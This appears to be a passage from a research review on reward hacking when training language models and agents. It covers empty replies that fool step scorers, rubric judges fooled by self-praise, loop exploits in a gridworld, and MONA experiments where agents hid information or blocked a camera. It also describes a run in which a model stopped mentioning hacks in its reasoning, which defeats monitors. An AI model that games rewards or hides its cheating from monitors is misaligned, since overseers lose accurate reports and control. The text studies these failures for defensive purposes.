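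- *Empty answers.* In every run that trained only on step scores, the model eventually started to hack them. In the main run this happened at step 270, when step scores rose while correctness fell sharply. The model wrote replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The network scores a step before it can see that no solution follows, so it gave these replies high scores. The reported test results come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't include this decline.
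- *One giant step.* With a different way of comparing responses, the model put its whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the comparison per token instead of per step.
- *Repetition.* In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed.

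The last case shows that a check on the final answer can fail too. The checker graded the answers correctly but didn't evaluate the rest of the text.

Training can also credit steps based on final answers, without a network to judge each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes VinePPO, which has the model finish a partial solution several times and uses the average result as that partial solution's value. If three in ten attempts succeed before a step and eight in ten succeed after it, the step has raised the value by 0.5. A step that looks good but doesn't raise the success rate earns no credit. The method needs a reliable way to check answers.

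### Milestones for software and web agents

Milestones are more reliable in software tasks because the agent can run tests along the way. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a language model to fix bugs and reward it for changes in two scores.

The first score is the share of relevant files that the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 once its name appears in a search and 1 once the agent has read it. The list of relevant files comes from annotations in the training data or from the reference solution. This makes the score slightly too rigid, because an agent that fixes the bug in a file outside the list earns nothing for finding that file.

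The second score starts with the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed. It subtracts 0.1 if any test that used to pass now fails, plus half the share of such tests. Suppose a bug has two failing tests and 100 passing ones. An agent that fixes one and breaks one has a score of

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.395.

The reward at each step is the change in a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.05 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Rereading a file adds nothing, and breaking a test subtracts as much as repairing it adds. This follows the idea of potential-based shaping, but the score doesn't return to 0 at the end, so a failed run can keep part of its milestone reward. The risk is limited because all the milestones together are worth 0.25, compared with 1 for passing the final tests. Earlier steps also receive a smaller share of each later change, so that a useful search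 gets some credit for the repair it made possible.

The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on two benchmarks, averaged over four attempts.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 |
| Final tests only | 59.4 | 34.7 |
| Final tests and files found | 60.7 | 35.8 |
| Final tests and tests fixed along the way | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| All three | 63.8 | 39.3 |

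The milestones helped the agent fix more bugs as well as reach more milestones. They also reduced the average number of turns on SWE-bench Verified from 115.5 to 81.8. Performance fell when Cui and colleagues gave the milestones too much weight. They argue that the method's design prevents reward hacking, but the benchmark scores don't measure attempts to cheat. The training and the benchmarks both use tests to judge success, so a patch that passes without fixing the bug would count as a success in both.

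Web tasks usually have no such tests, so a language model has to write the milestones. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), agents that completed more of their generated subgoals also succeeded more often. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.503 before reinforcement learning and 0.516 after it. If training had taught the agent to complete subgoals without doing the task, the correlation should have fallen. But the correlation is only moderate, so in many runs subgoal completion still doesn't match success.

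The specification causes some of those disagreements. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that web agents sometimes complete the task by a valid route that skips a generated subgoal. A reward that required every subgoal would be too low for these runs.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) bases the reward on whether the agent succeeds. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn milestone reward. In a failed run, the agent also receives a base reward at every step, equal to the share of milestones it has reached. The base reward lets the agent learn from failed runs, but an agent stuck after four of five milestones receives 0.8 per step for staying there. Zhang and colleagues' robot began to hack its reward when they rewarded it for its level of progress in this way. Whether the same happens here depends on the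 size of the reward for success and on how training compares long runs with short ones.

### Rubrics as lists of stages

Many questions have neither a single correct answer nor a test to run. For these, developers often write a rubric for each prompt, and a judge model decides which criteria the response meets. If criterion *k* has weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

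R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …).

A rubric's criteria resemble stages that the model can complete in any order, and the judge serves as the labelling function. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models graded the same responses as a panel but did not influence training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how many of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit were rejected by the whole panel. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark.

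| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medical | from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |

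With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. A judge that was right about four times in five before training was therefore wrong about most of the new credit by the end. This happened because training reinforces responses the judge overrates, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of its accuracy later in training.

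In most errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed a claim that the answer never made, or gave credit just for mentioning the right topic. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug's main side effect and when to call a doctor, a judge might accept an answer that gives only the side effect. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the other judge, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Splitting such a criterion in two should prevent some of these errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues found them with both judges at every stage of training.

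A panel of leading models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They had it write responses with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to produce the same text with and without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward did not reveal the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a more direct check and has a stronger judge from another model family grade responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps.

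### When the rubric leaves something out

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Even when the strong judge was used for training, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger gap in medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of rubric content by five points, but their appropriateness, measured with criteria not used in training, fell by 28 points to less than half its original level. Two judges compared the answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers in about two thirds of the pairs, and the other in nearly all of them. The same pattern appeared at both model sizes and in every repetition.

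The problem again comes from adding up points, because points for extra content can make up for harm elsewhere. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed total rubric scores rising while the scores for some aspects fell. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria for completeness and two for accuracy, all with equal weight. If a response goes from meeting three completeness criteria to six, and from two accuracy criteria to one, its total rises from 5 to 7 points out of 10. Xia and colleagues instead compare responses separately on each aspect, so an aspect with many criteria doesn't dominate. In chat, science and medical tasks, this reduced the hacking and made improvement steadier. It can't help with an aspect that has no criteria, so they use a general preference score to find missing criteria.

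Models can also gain points by praising their own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some responses included claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric, and the judge rewarded those claims. The scores fell when the researchers regraded these responses with instructions to require supporting text. After 600 steps of one training run, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2% of prompts. The method learns from differences between responses, so the rubric no longer gave the model any guidance on those prompts.

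### Arrow tiles in a gridworld

These studies rely on other models to judge quality. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) instead used small grid worlds in which code computes both the reward the agent sees and a hidden measure of the intended task. They gave the agents a text picture of the grid and a list of actions, but didn't explain the goal.

Their Boat Race is a small version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward whenever it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction, even if it keeps crossing the same one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, ended up repeatedly stepping on and off a single tile. In one run, it kept doing this even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

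Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning. Before training, these models did badly on both measures. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned the same loop and earned a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden scores were near 0.

A larger Qwen model that completed laps without training earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models found the loop at once and never tried a lap. But even a model that had tried one would have earned only about two points more visible reward than it got from the loop. A reward machine like the one suggested for CoastRunners would have made the loop worthless, though Çağatan and Zhao didn't test one.

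They tested whether assigning credit to steps more precisely helps, using a method that compares actions taken from the same state in different runs. In the two environments they report, the agents learned the same bad policies as before. In one, the agent should avoid a shortcut whether or not a supervisor is present, but the reward penalizes the shortcut only when the supervisor is there. Dividing that reward more precisely among the steps can't add a penalty for taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent.

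Describing the goal helped more. When one untrained Qwen model was told to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. That was still less than half the score of the model that completed laps without being told to.

### Approval that looks ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different approach, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to set up an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one. Under MONA, a step gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who considers whether the step is likely to lead to good results.

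Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 40% of the time and trivial tests every time. An overseer gives the model 0.5 for writing thorough tests and 0.1 for writing trivial ones.

| Credit for writing the tests | Thorough | Trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Later reward plus approval | 0.9 | 1.1 |
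| Approval only (MONA) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Adding approval to the ordinary reward isn't enough here, because the later reward still favours trivial tests. Cutting the link between the tests and that reward protects against this.

One of the three experiments used a task of this kind, and ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, under a reward that favoured decisions based on nationality. Ordinary training taught it to hide information about nationality in the first step for use in the second. In the third, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push only one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more than one. MONA prevented the exploit in all three experiments. Farquhar and colleagues measured the intended behaviour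 separately from the training reward, so they could tell that the behaviour had improved and not just that the model scored lower on a bad reward.

A drawback of MONA is that the agent can't discover a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. Ordinary training can reinforce an odd first move that leads to an excellent result ten steps later, but MONA can't unless the overseer sees the move's value in advance. The running robot of Toro Icarte and colleagues had a similar problem when it learned each stage separately and overshot its turning points. An overseer could correct that by approving of braking, but somebody would have to know that braking helps.

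MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step, such as an answer that flatters the overseer. If the overseer bases approval on how earlier runs turned out, the later reward can influence the first step again. The method therefore works best where people can judge a step before seeing its result.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. This changed what the model disclosed. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model could also reduce it by not writing about them.

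Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

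If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, though a difference between two runs could still be due to chance.

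The case involves a penalty on reasoning rather than a stage specification, so it supports only by analogy the idea that specifications move reward hacking elsewhere. The closest equivalent in a stage specification would be a rubric that deducted points whenever a response mentioned taking a shortcut. A model could avoid the deduction by taking no shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and would receive the same reward either way.
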